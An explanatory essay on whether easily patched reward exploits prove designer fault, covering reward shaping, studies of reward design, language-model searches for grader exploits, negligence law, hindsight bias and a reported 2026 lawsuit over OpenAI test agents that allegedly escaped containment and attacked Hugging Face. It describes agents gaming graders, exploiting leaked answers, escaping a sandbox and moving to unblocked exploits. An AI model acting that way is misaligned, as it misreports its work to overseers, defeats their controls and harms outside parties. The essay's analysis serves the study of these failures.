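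A duty to test needs a limit, because no designer can test everything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), in an entry on moral ignorance, notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs would be poor advice, while a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree is too vague to help much. Testing can also miss flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large reinforcement-learning run, describes a team that audited its environments before training and still merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. Some of those fixes were for broken tasks rather than exploits, but the number shows that even a team that checks its work beforehand may need to make repairs later.

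The skipped test must also be one that would have found the flaw, and that depends on the tester. In *Auditing Reward Hackability*, one language model found exploitable flaws in 22.4% of 49 coding tasks, while a stronger one found them in 57.8%. A designer with access only to the weaker model could have tested conscientiously and still missed more than half of what the stronger one would find.

The critics can soundly argue that a designer was at fault for failing to test, but the length of the repair is irrelevant to that argument. Designers have a duty to test because they know exploits are likely and because of what an exploit could damage. A designer who skipped an obvious test would be just as much at fault if the repair had taken a month.

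### When a short repair does count

The length of the repair is relevant when the search and the checking would also have taken little effort, because then the flaw would have been easy to prevent. That can happen when the designer had already done most of the search. Popov and colleagues published their brick rule alongside the assumption that a brick could reach such a height only if the arm was holding it. If they wrote down that assumption before training, the obvious next step was to ask how else the measured point could get 3 cm above the table, a question with closer to five answers than 300. But the assumption is not evidence of fault if they wrote it down only after seeing the flip.

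A short repair also suggests the flaw was foreseeable when the flaw belongs to a small, well-known family and there are only a few places to look. *Avalon-M1* found that one public coding environment, SWE-Gym, exposed the official solution through the project's history, and that another had left reference solutions on a side branch. Several teams have now reported leaks like these. Anyone who builds such an environment today can search the history and branches in minutes. Deleting the answers does not normally stop an agent from solving the task honestly, so a one-line repair is a fair measure of what the designer failed to do.

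The case for fault is clearest once someone has reported the flipped brick, because the designer no longer has to search for the flaw. If the designer has a repair that blocks the flip and still accepts genuine grasps, but leaves the old rule in place or copies it into the next project, then preventing the exploit would have required little more than writing one line.

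## Could a careful designer have found the flaw in advance?

A designer can look for exploits before any have been seen, either by working out on paper which behaviors the reward favors or by using another program to search for exploits. Both methods have improved since the 1990s, so what a careful designer could have found depends partly on when they looked.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

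In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to both keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

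Suppose the bonus was proportional to the distance gained toward the goal. If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres and the goal is outside it, each lap takes the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away. The agent collects the bonus for the first 60 metres, receives no penalty for the rest, and ends up where it started.

The obvious repair is to charge as much for moving away as the reward pays for moving closer. Under the same assumption, that makes the program shorter:

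```
As written:
  if new distance < old distance:
     reward = k × (old distance − new distance)

Repaired:
  reward = k × (old distance − new distance)
```

A designer could have found this flaw in a few minutes, without a training run, by asking what the agent would earn for going nowhere. But in 1998 the designer had to think of that question, because nobody had yet published a general rule for which bonuses were safe.

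### A bonus that the agent cannot farm

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, supplied that rule a year later. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states that look closer to success. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. The theorem is that adding this bonus to a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever potentials the designer picks. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: a bonus of any other form may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. They traced some "well-known 'bugs'" in earlier bonuses to this cause, so researchers already knew by then that such bonuses could misfire.

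Klassen's slides show the difference on a short row of positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. To get the agent to the goal sooner, a designer might add 3 points for each step towards it. Alternatively, the designer could give the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so that a step forward adds 3 points and a step back subtracts 3.

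| Move | No bonus | 3 points for each step forward | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, the agent gains a point on every round trip and can repeat the trip indefinitely, so never finishing eventually earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. With potentials, the agent loses 2 points on every round trip, as it did before the designer added anything.

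The factor γ matters when later rewards count for less. Take two positions with potentials of 0 and 3, and let γ be 0.9. If the designer gave 3 points for the step forward and deducted 3 for the step back, the deduction would come one step later and count for only 2.7, leaving a gain of 0.3 on each loop. Under the formula, the step forward earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, which the discounted deduction cancels.

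The same cancellation happens on longer routes. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the agent continues. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's total by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best.

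A designer who forgot in 2005 to penalize riding away would have less of an excuse than one who forgot in 1997, because the later designer could have looked up a rule that excludes the mistake. Both would need the same repair, of the same length, so the difference in fault here comes from the knowledge available at the time.

Publishing the rule did not bring it into general use. More than two decades later, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that 13 clearly rewarded or penalised behaviour as a means to good driving, and that another two arguably did. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Most of the reward functions, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three of the review's eight sanity checks, the first of which is whether such bonuses are safe.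 Knox and colleagues also note that the field's standard textbook gives only four paragraphs to designing a reward when no measure of performance is available. A student who had learned from the textbook could reasonably plead ignorance, but that plea is harder to accept from researchers publishing on self-driving cars at leading venues.

### Flaws that the theorem does not cover

Following the theorem keeps a bonus from distorting the underlying reward, but that reward may already be wrong. In the boat race, for example, a bonus of the approved form would have kept whatever policy the game's points already favoured. The theorem also doesn't help when a coding agent can rewrite its own test, because the agent then gets full reward for a false pass.

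The guarantee also covers only the best policy, not what an agent learns on the way to it. The brick flip, for instance, probably earned less reward than stacking. Even so, the formula might have helped. The original rule seems to have given a reward of 0.25 for every step that the brick stayed upside down. If the designers had given the lifted brick a potential of 0.25, with γ at 0.99, the agent would have earned about 0.25 once for the flip and lost 0.0025 for each step it left the brick there.

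Time limits can also create a flaw. If a program stops every attempt after 150 steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) has not shrunk to zero, so the agent can gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out. A designer who knows about this problem can prevent it by giving every ending the same potential.

Other checks on paper cover more cases than the theorem. One, from Knox and colleagues, takes two journeys that people agree on how to rank and tests whether the better one gets the higher reward. This would reveal the flaw in the boat's score if someone thought to compare a finished race with endless circling. Their check for loopholes starts from the behaviour of trained agents, so a designer cannot complete it before training. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that checking by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour is impractical in a domain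 as complex as driving. The review found no comprehensive framework for doing it automatically.

### Thirty designers and a hungry agent

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how people write rewards for a task small enough that the researchers could check every answer. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

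The researchers first ran the experiment without people. They drew the four numbers from a fixed set of nine values, discarded combinations that plainly rewarded staying at the water, and trained agents on the remaining 5,196 reward functions. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the reward functions again by true score. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function led to a total true score of about 94,000 over training with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 with 0.99.

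A small trial run establishes less about a reward if the designer then changes the training settings for the full run, because the reward has not been tested with the new settings.

For the second part, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities who had used reinforcement learning in research, studied it as researchers or passed an in-depth course. They called the participants experts, though all but one were students. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for anyone whose agent finished in the top ten. Booth and colleagues then worked out the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the true score.

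Sixteen of the 30 reward functions failed to encode the task. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions worked, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Twenty-two people had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had passed over one that did far better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

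The participants talked aloud as they worked, and the transcripts suggest why so many rewards failed. Most of the participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a number to match. Only 30% remarked that rewards accumulate. One of them reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these values:

| Condition | Reward per step |
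|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. In the hardest layout of the grid this participant used, the food is nine steps from the water, so the agent has about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it becomes thirsty again. If it gets there in time, it earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps out, eats about ten times before thirst returns, and loses 1 on each of the nine steps back. By this rough calculation, the whole trip takes about 28 steps and earns about 2.4, compared with 8.4 for drinking for 28 steps.

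Nearly all the participants (97%) added rewards beyond the true score, although every available algorithm could have learned from the true score alone. Popov and colleagues needed extra rewards to train their robot arm, but the participants risked these mistakes unnecessarily.

### When most designers make the same mistake

An error this common is weak evidence that any one designer was careless, as with the sanity checks that most driving papers failed. The study's conditions also favour leniency, because participants had an hour, their bonus depended on the agent's score, not the soundness of the reward, and the first 12 worked on a larger grid that the researchers later shrank because people were struggling. On the other hand, participants had only four numbers to get right, which is simpler than most real rewards.

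The result is a much stronger criticism of the field's usual practice. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, Booth and colleagues found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Trial and error is a reasonable way to make an agent learn faster, but it doesn't reliably show whether the reward describes the task. Most of the failures had a common cause, which designers could often have caught with a short calculation of the total reward an agent would get by staying in one place or going round in a loop. The reward functions for the circling bicycle and the agent at the water both fail that test.

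The frequency of the error partly excuses an individual designer, but the excuse weakens over time as designers learn how common the error is. A designer who knows that people with similar training get a toy problem wrong about half the time has reason to distrust their own first draft. Asking a colleague is sensible, but it may help less than expected if the colleague also ranks conditions from worst to best.

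### Setting a model to cheat

A language model can now do much of the search for flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. For each type, the research group wrote a grading program with a weakness and kept a secure grader for comparison. Some weaknesses were trivial, such as accepting any program that contained a certain comment. In a harder one, the grader worked out the expected answers from inputs that the submitted program could alter.

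The researchers trained several models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. In ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all. A trial run without exploits is therefore weak evidence that a grader is sound, because an agent may not use a loophole that it could find if told to look.

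The 35% could be either too high or too low as a guide to real tasks. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit, and real tasks seldom include such hints. But both models were small, and the extra training mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find, rather than teaching them new ones.

Stronger models have since searched real benchmarks for exploits. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) report that models found exploits in 16% of 1,968 tasks without seeing the grading code. Xiaomi's developers made such a search a condition of training. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, they gave their cheating agent examples of exploits from early experiments and had it look for new ones. It found many that they had never seen during training and that their existing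 clean-up did not block.

They also had a coding agent attempt each coding task four times. An auditing agent judged every solution against the task description, then compared its verdict with the reward. A solution that passed the tests but looked wrong to the auditor pointed to a gap in the tests. This check can catch a faulty grader even if nobody has tried to cheat it.

### Does cheap search raise the standard of care?

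Teams that train coding agents can probably afford to look for exploits in advance. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes three rounds of attacks on about 50 tasks, with checks on whether the successful ones were real exploits. This took a few hours of computing and cost $14.36 in model fees. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would cost about $2,900. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model. A team with that budget can hardly claim that looking for exploits was too expensive, although an agent that probes each environment at length, as Xiaomi's did, would cost more than these brief attacks.

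Careful human work is not an adequate substitute. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. The audit then found exploits in 23 of the 100 tasks it attacked from the repaired version. However, a more persistent attack on 61 scientific tasks found no exploits.

These tools raise the standard only for designers who could have used them, which excludes whoever trained the boat agent in 2016. The duty to test hasn't changed, but a designer in this field now needs a better reason for not testing.

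Finding no exploit in a task still leaves a good deal of doubt about whether it has one. The audit's stronger model found exploits in at least 17 (45%) of the 38 tasks where the weaker model found none. Repeating the search also helps, since three runs with the stronger model found exploits in 28, 29 and 28 tasks, but in 35 different tasks in total.

The search can also raise false alarms. When the stronger model could not see the official fix for a bug, 31% of its successful "exploits" turned out to be that fix. Telling real exploits from legitimate solutions requires a known correct answer or a careful reviewer, so the search is less worthwhile for a designer who has neither.

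How much a search misses depends partly on how the tasks are built. Zhong and colleagues used a small model to find and repair exploits, then had a stronger one attack the repaired tasks. On KernelBench, where every task shares one grading program, the stronger model's success rate fell from 76% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, where tasks have their own tests, it fell only from 39% to 17%. Searches outside software also miss flaws. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on simulated regulations rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that real authorities later closed.

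Xiaomi's developers kept auditing after a clean result because an agent that improves during training may find shortcuts that the earlier search missed. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. With about 25,000 attempts in each training step, that could still mean nearly 500 confirmed cases per step, not counting any the auditors failed to recognise.

This approach works only if a program can cheat thousands of times without harm and the designer can then check whether it succeeded. Coding tasks and many simulated tasks allow this, but a fusion reactor does not. A simulator would have shown the misuse of the reactor's magnetic coils only if someone had already thought to model the strain on the machine. For systems like that, a careful designer still has to consult physicists before the first run.

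## How do courts judge a precaution that looks cheap afterwards?

A worker falls through a gap in a floor, and the next morning the employer nails a board across it. At the trial, the worker's lawyer asks why the board was not there the day before. People make the same argument when they blame a designer for a reward exploit because it was easy to patch. American courts have long dealt with such arguments and mostly do not let juries hear them.

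### The board nailed up the next morning

In US federal courts, *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using a repair made after the harm to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule applies to any later measure that would have made the harm less likely. The advisory committee behind the rule meant it to cover repairs, new safety devices, changes in company rules and the dismissal of an employee. It would presumably also cover a patch to a reward function made after an agent had hurt someone.

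One of the committee's two reasons was that a repair is poor evidence of earlier fault, because people also make repairs after accidents that were nobody's fault or were the injured person's own. The committee quoted Baron Bramwell, an English judge, who in *Hart v Lancashire & Yorkshire Railway* (1869) refused to accept that the world must once have been foolish just because it "gets wiser as it gets older". The committee conceded that this reason would not justify the rule on its own, since a repair might still be a sign of fault and courts generally admit weak evidence. The short fix that raised the chance of carelessness from 30% to 33% is an example of such weak evidence.

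The committee's other reason, which it found "more impressive", was that the law should not discourage people from making things safer. If a repair could be used to prove fault, a defendant might leave the gap open until the trial was over. Critics reply that a sensible lawyer would advise closing it before then, because a second fall through the same gap would be much harder to defend.

Both reasons appear in *Morse v. Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway* (1883), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court abandoned its earlier practice of admitting evidence of later repairs. The judges reasoned that more careful people are more likely to add safeguards after an accident, so treating the safeguards as an admission of fault would penalise people for being careful and reward those who did nothing. In *Columbia & Puget Sound Railroad v. Hawthorne* (1892), a case about a falling pulley in a sawmill, the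 US Supreme Court added that such evidence distracts jurors from the real issue and prejudices them against the defendant.

The Minnesota argument applies well to reward designers. If two teams have the same flaw, the one that patches it overnight and publishes an account is probably more careful. Most of what outsiders know about easy patches comes from people who volunteered the information, and they will probably publish fewer accounts if readers treat each one as an admission of fault.

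Claimants may still use a later repair for other purposes, such as showing who controlled the thing that caused the harm, or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes it. The committee cited *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown* (1961), in which the claimant blamed a plane crash on a badly designed alternator shaft. The appeals court allowed evidence that the manufacturer had later changed the design, because it showed that a safer one was feasible. But a defendant can usually keep such evidence out by conceding feasibility, and a reward designer would lose almost nothing by doing so. Popov and colleagues could clearly have added one more condition to their brick rule. The dispute is over whether they could have known which condition to add, which the later repair does not show.

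Since 1997, the rule's text has made clear that the exclusion covers only measures taken after the harm in question. If a developer patched a flaw in one product in March but left it in another that hurt someone in June, the jury could hear about the March patch. That patch is also much better evidence of fault than one made after the injury, because it shows that the developer already knew about the flaw.

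*Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, discusses a harder case, in which a defendant makes a repair before knowing that anyone has been hurt. Software developers must often be in this position, since they patch products that many strangers use. Some courts protect these repairs too. In *Johnson v. State* (2010), an Arizona court reasoned that fear of claims from unknown people can also deter a defendant from improving safety.

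### The barge with nobody aboard

Even if the jury never hears about the repair, it may still have to decide whether the defendant should have taken the precaution earlier. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug checked her mooring lines badly, and all six barges drifted off. A tanker's propeller then made a hole near the bottom of the *Anna C*. Two tugs that came to help had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

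Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the risk rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that the burden is real, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that in a busy wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

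Economists later turned the formula into a general cost-benefit test for negligence. The most useful part of the case for reward exploits is that Hand counted B as the burden of keeping a person on board, which is the cost of noticing that something has gone wrong. If he had counted only the cost of running a pump once someone knew about the leak, B would have been close to zero, because the pumps were already there. The owner also did not have to predict that a tanker's propeller would cause the damage, since a bargee could have found a leak whatever had caused it.

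### The price of the line and the price of the search

Suppose a company trains an agent to run a customer's sorting machine and rewards it for each item that passes a sensor. The agent learns to fling items past the sensor and ruins $10,000 worth of goods. An engineer who charges $100 an hour then spends half an hour adding a speed limit. Suppose also that, given what the company knew before training, the chance of this damage was 20%. These figures are invented.

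The customer's lawyer treats the line of code as the precaution. It cost $50, while the expected loss was 0.20 × $10,000, or $2,000. Since $50 is less than $2,000, leaving out the line was negligent.

The company's lawyer replies that the repair costs $50 only for someone who already knows what to write. Before training, an engineer would have needed 40 hours to find the flaw by reviewing the reward and watching trial runs. B is then $4,000 for the search plus $50 for the repair. Since $4,050 is more than $2,000, the company was not negligent.

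| Precaution | B | P × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line of code | $50 | $2,000 | Negligent |
| A 40-hour search, then the line | $4,050 | $2,000 | Not negligent |
| The same search, with $1 million at stake | $4,050 | $200,000 | Negligent |
| A $300 automated search, then the line | $350 | $2,000 | Negligent |

The repair is the same length in every row, but the verdict changes with the cost of the search and the size of the loss. For a loss of $10,000, the company would have had to search for up to 19.5 hours.

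Including the search cost does not always favour the designer. The company's lawyer attributes all 40 hours to one flaw, but the same search might have exposed others. If it would have found three flaws, each with an expected loss of $2,000, then spending about $4,150 would have prevented $6,000 of expected losses, and skipping the search was negligent. However, a search that finds a flaw only half the time prevents only half the expected loss. The fair comparison is between the whole cost of a search and all the losses it could reasonably have been expected to prevent.

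Claimants normally choose which missing precaution to complain about, and they would often do better to name a modest search than the missing line of code, even though the code's low cost makes it tempting. If two hours of watching a trial run would have shown items flying past the sensor, B is $250, including the repair, and the company can no longer argue that nobody knew where to look.

### A safer design that was available

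When a product injures someone, many American courts judge the design rather than how carefully the designer worked. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of the law, set out the test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant generally has to show that the alternative was available when the defendant sold the product, or reasonably could have been. Courts consider the alternative's cost, how well the product would still have worked, and whether the change would have created new dangers.

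This test is easier for a claimant to meet when the fix is simple. Someone hurt by a badly designed press may have to pay an engineer to devise a better one, estimate its cost and show that it would still press metal. A one-line patch spares the claimant most of that work, because it adds almost nothing to the cost of each copy and anyone can run the patched program. Even where Rule 407 excludes evidence of the defendant's own patch, the claimant's expert can write a similar one and demonstrate it to the jury.

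The words "foreseeable" and "available" are the designer's main protection, and a court could read "available" in two ways. If a line of code is available whenever the programming language allows it, almost any reward flaw with a short fix would be a design defect, as long as the general risk was foreseeable. But if the court asks whether the knowledge needed to choose that line was available, the difficulty of finding the fix matters again. The court would then treat the circling bicycle of 1998 more leniently than the same mistake made after Ng and colleagues published their rule.

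A claimant must also show that the alternative would have worked. A patch that blocks an exploit but rejects honest solutions is not obviously a better design, and Zeng and colleagues found that unchecked patches sometimes did this.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows that a cheap fix is most damaging to a defendant that already knew about the flaw. The case concerned the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. Evidence indicated that improvements costing a total of $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Ford declined to pay for them even though its own crash tests had revealed the weakness, so it could not argue that the flaw would have been expensive to find.

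States differ in how they apply these tests. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A designer there may have to justify the missing search, without the claimant first having to prove what it would have cost. Whether an AI system is a product is also in dispute. Florida treated ChatGPT as a defective product when it sued OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

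### How far does knowing the outcome distort a judgement?

Judges can keep evidence of a later repair from the jury, but jurors will still know that the accident happened. In the sorting machine example, a 40-hour search was not worthwhile at a 20% risk, but it would have been at any risk above 40.5%. A juror who has seen photographs of the broken goods may find it hard to believe that the risk was only 20%.

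The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, now called hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, students read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group did not know how the war had ended. Four other groups of about 20 students each read that a different one of the outcomes had happened.

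| Outcome | Average estimate without an outcome | Average estimate when told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students who thought an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than other students did. This was true of every outcome, including those that had not happened. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still too high.

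In Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), some participants imagined a hearing at which a city had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding at a drawbridge. Others imagined a trial after the city had decided against it and a flood had damaged someone's property. Both groups saw essentially the same evidence about the risk. In the first group, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent for not having taken it. Warning a third group about hindsight made no significant difference.

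A city that followed the majority at the hearing would therefore have lost in front of the majority at the trial. Some of that gap may come from the different attitudes that a budget hearing and a trial with a victim call for, rather than from hindsight bias. Seeing a flood can also be a rational reason to think floods more likely. If half the available forecasts put the yearly risk at 5% and half at 15%, one flood should raise the average estimate from 10% to 12.5%. But the city did not have that evidence when it decided, so a finding of negligence should not rely on it.

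Gregory Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006) more closely addresses whether a designer should have seen a particular line. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a skilled person at the time, but courts usually decide this later, when they have already seen the invention. Mandel gave law students a technical problem and asked whether a solution would have been obvious. For a baseball that helped beginners learn different pitches, 24% of students who had not seen the invention said yes, compared with 76% of those who had. For a fishing lure, it was 23% compared with 59%. Telling students to avoid hindsight did not reliably remove the effect.

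If anything, a reward designer faces a harder problem than the inventor in Mandel's task, because the inventor knew there was a problem to solve.

Hindsight bias is smaller on average across the research than these legal experiments suggest. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham (1991), in *The Hindsight Bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who do not.

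In the flood experiment, an average shift would have raised the share in favour of the precaution from 24% to about 38%, not 57%. That would still be enough to change the verdict in a close case, but not to make a fair-minded jury find fault where the case for the precaution had been hopeless. Hindsight bias is therefore a reason to distrust marginal findings of designer fault, rather than all of them.

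Hindsight bias has a better remedy for reward functions than for floods. An investigator can give the original rule to engineers who haven't heard about the exploit, allow them as much time as a careful designer would have spent, and count how many find the flaw. If most of them do, the designer has little excuse. If only one in twenty does, the flaw probably seems obvious only because people already know about it.

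### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, agents running on experimental models had reached the public internet from a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. In its filing, the state put the number of agents at about 700, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said its investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. If so, the attack was close to a reward exploit, with an outside company as the victim.

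The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It opens by alleging that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models could act destructively to complete a task, and deliberately removed safeguards while testing them. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. This opening argument does not depend on the repair being easy.

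These allegations concern a type of failure, so the state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, any more than the barge owner had to predict the propeller. It alleges that the company ran dangerous tests in a weak enclosure with nobody watching properly. If the state can prove the missed signs, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the search would have been too burdensome, because the evidence was already there.

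OpenAI told reporters that it had made an extensive effort to understand and address the problem. A spokesperson listed a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to the affected organisations and stronger safeguards across its research systems (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

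OpenAI's new safeguards are later repairs of the kind Rule 407 covers. Xinhua lists more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. The federal rule does not bind the San Francisco Superior Court, where the state filed its case, but the advisory committee named section 1151 of the California Evidence Code as a comparable rule. It is uncertain how much evidence section 1151 would exclude, because the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not ordinary negligence. The state also wants an order to end the alleged danger, and a judge may have to hear what OpenAI has changed before deciding whether the order is needed.

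The point about other labs resembles a defence of common practice, which Hand dealt with in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios to receive the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting a cheap and available device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that evaluation groups such as METR have told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. Under Hand's approach, this common practice would help explain what OpenAI did but would not necessarily excuse it.

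The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Earlier escapes could have given the company notice of the danger, but only those it knew about before July can count towards what it should have foreseen then.

California has sued two OpenAI entities, seeking court orders, the return of money and profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each entity. In his newsletter on 22 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of having "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling on any of the claims had been reported by early December.

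## Does a patched agent move to a neighbouring exploit?

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if a patch closes one exploit but leaves the incentive unchanged, a reinforcement-learning agent may move to a similar exploit that the patch does not cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such an exploit the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the permitted strategy most like the forbidden one. If agents usually behave this way, an easy patch may not fix much.

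### From heroin to cocaine

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, for which Yudkowsky wrote, illustrates the idea with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When its programmers make it more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so they add a 100-point penalty for that. It switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts looking for a new one that isn't on the list. They penalise forcing any such drug on people, and it plans to build a machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more penalty it goes back to helping with the rubbish, and this seems fine until it becomes able to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

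Several of these patches work until the agent becomes capable enough to find a new exploit. A period without exploits after a patch may therefore mean only that the agent has not found the next one yet.

The argument can be put formally. Let S be the set of strategies the agent can find, B the set that patches block, and R(s) the proxy reward for strategy s. The agent picks

s* = argmax R(s), over all s in S but not in B

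which means the highest-scoring strategy that nothing forbids. A patch enlarges B, and greater capability enlarges S. The strategy's true value to the designer does not appear in the expression at all.

Suppose the agent has three strategies, with invented scores:

| Strategy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 100 | 0 |
| Variant of the exploit | 98 | 2 |
| Honest work | 80 | 80 |

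Without a patch, the agent picks the exploit. If the designer blocks the exploit, the agent picks the variant, and the true value rises from 0 to 2. The agent picks honest work only when the designer has blocked everything that scores above 80.

Blocking every variant that scores above 80 can be difficult. If there are ten, and the designer has a 90% chance of thinking of each, independently of the others, the chance of blocking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Missing just one leaves the designer with a strategy worth almost nothing.

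The designer could change the scores instead. Deducting 25 points for every form of cheating lowers the exploit's score to 75 and the variant's to 73, so honest work scores highest and the designer doesn't have to list the variants. If a detector catches cheating only half the time, the deduction has to be more than 40 points. It also has to be larger on harder tasks, because an agent that can earn only 30 points honestly will keep cheating until the expected deduction exceeds 70. If the detector recognises only the original exploit as cheating, the agent will switch to the variant, just as it would after a block.

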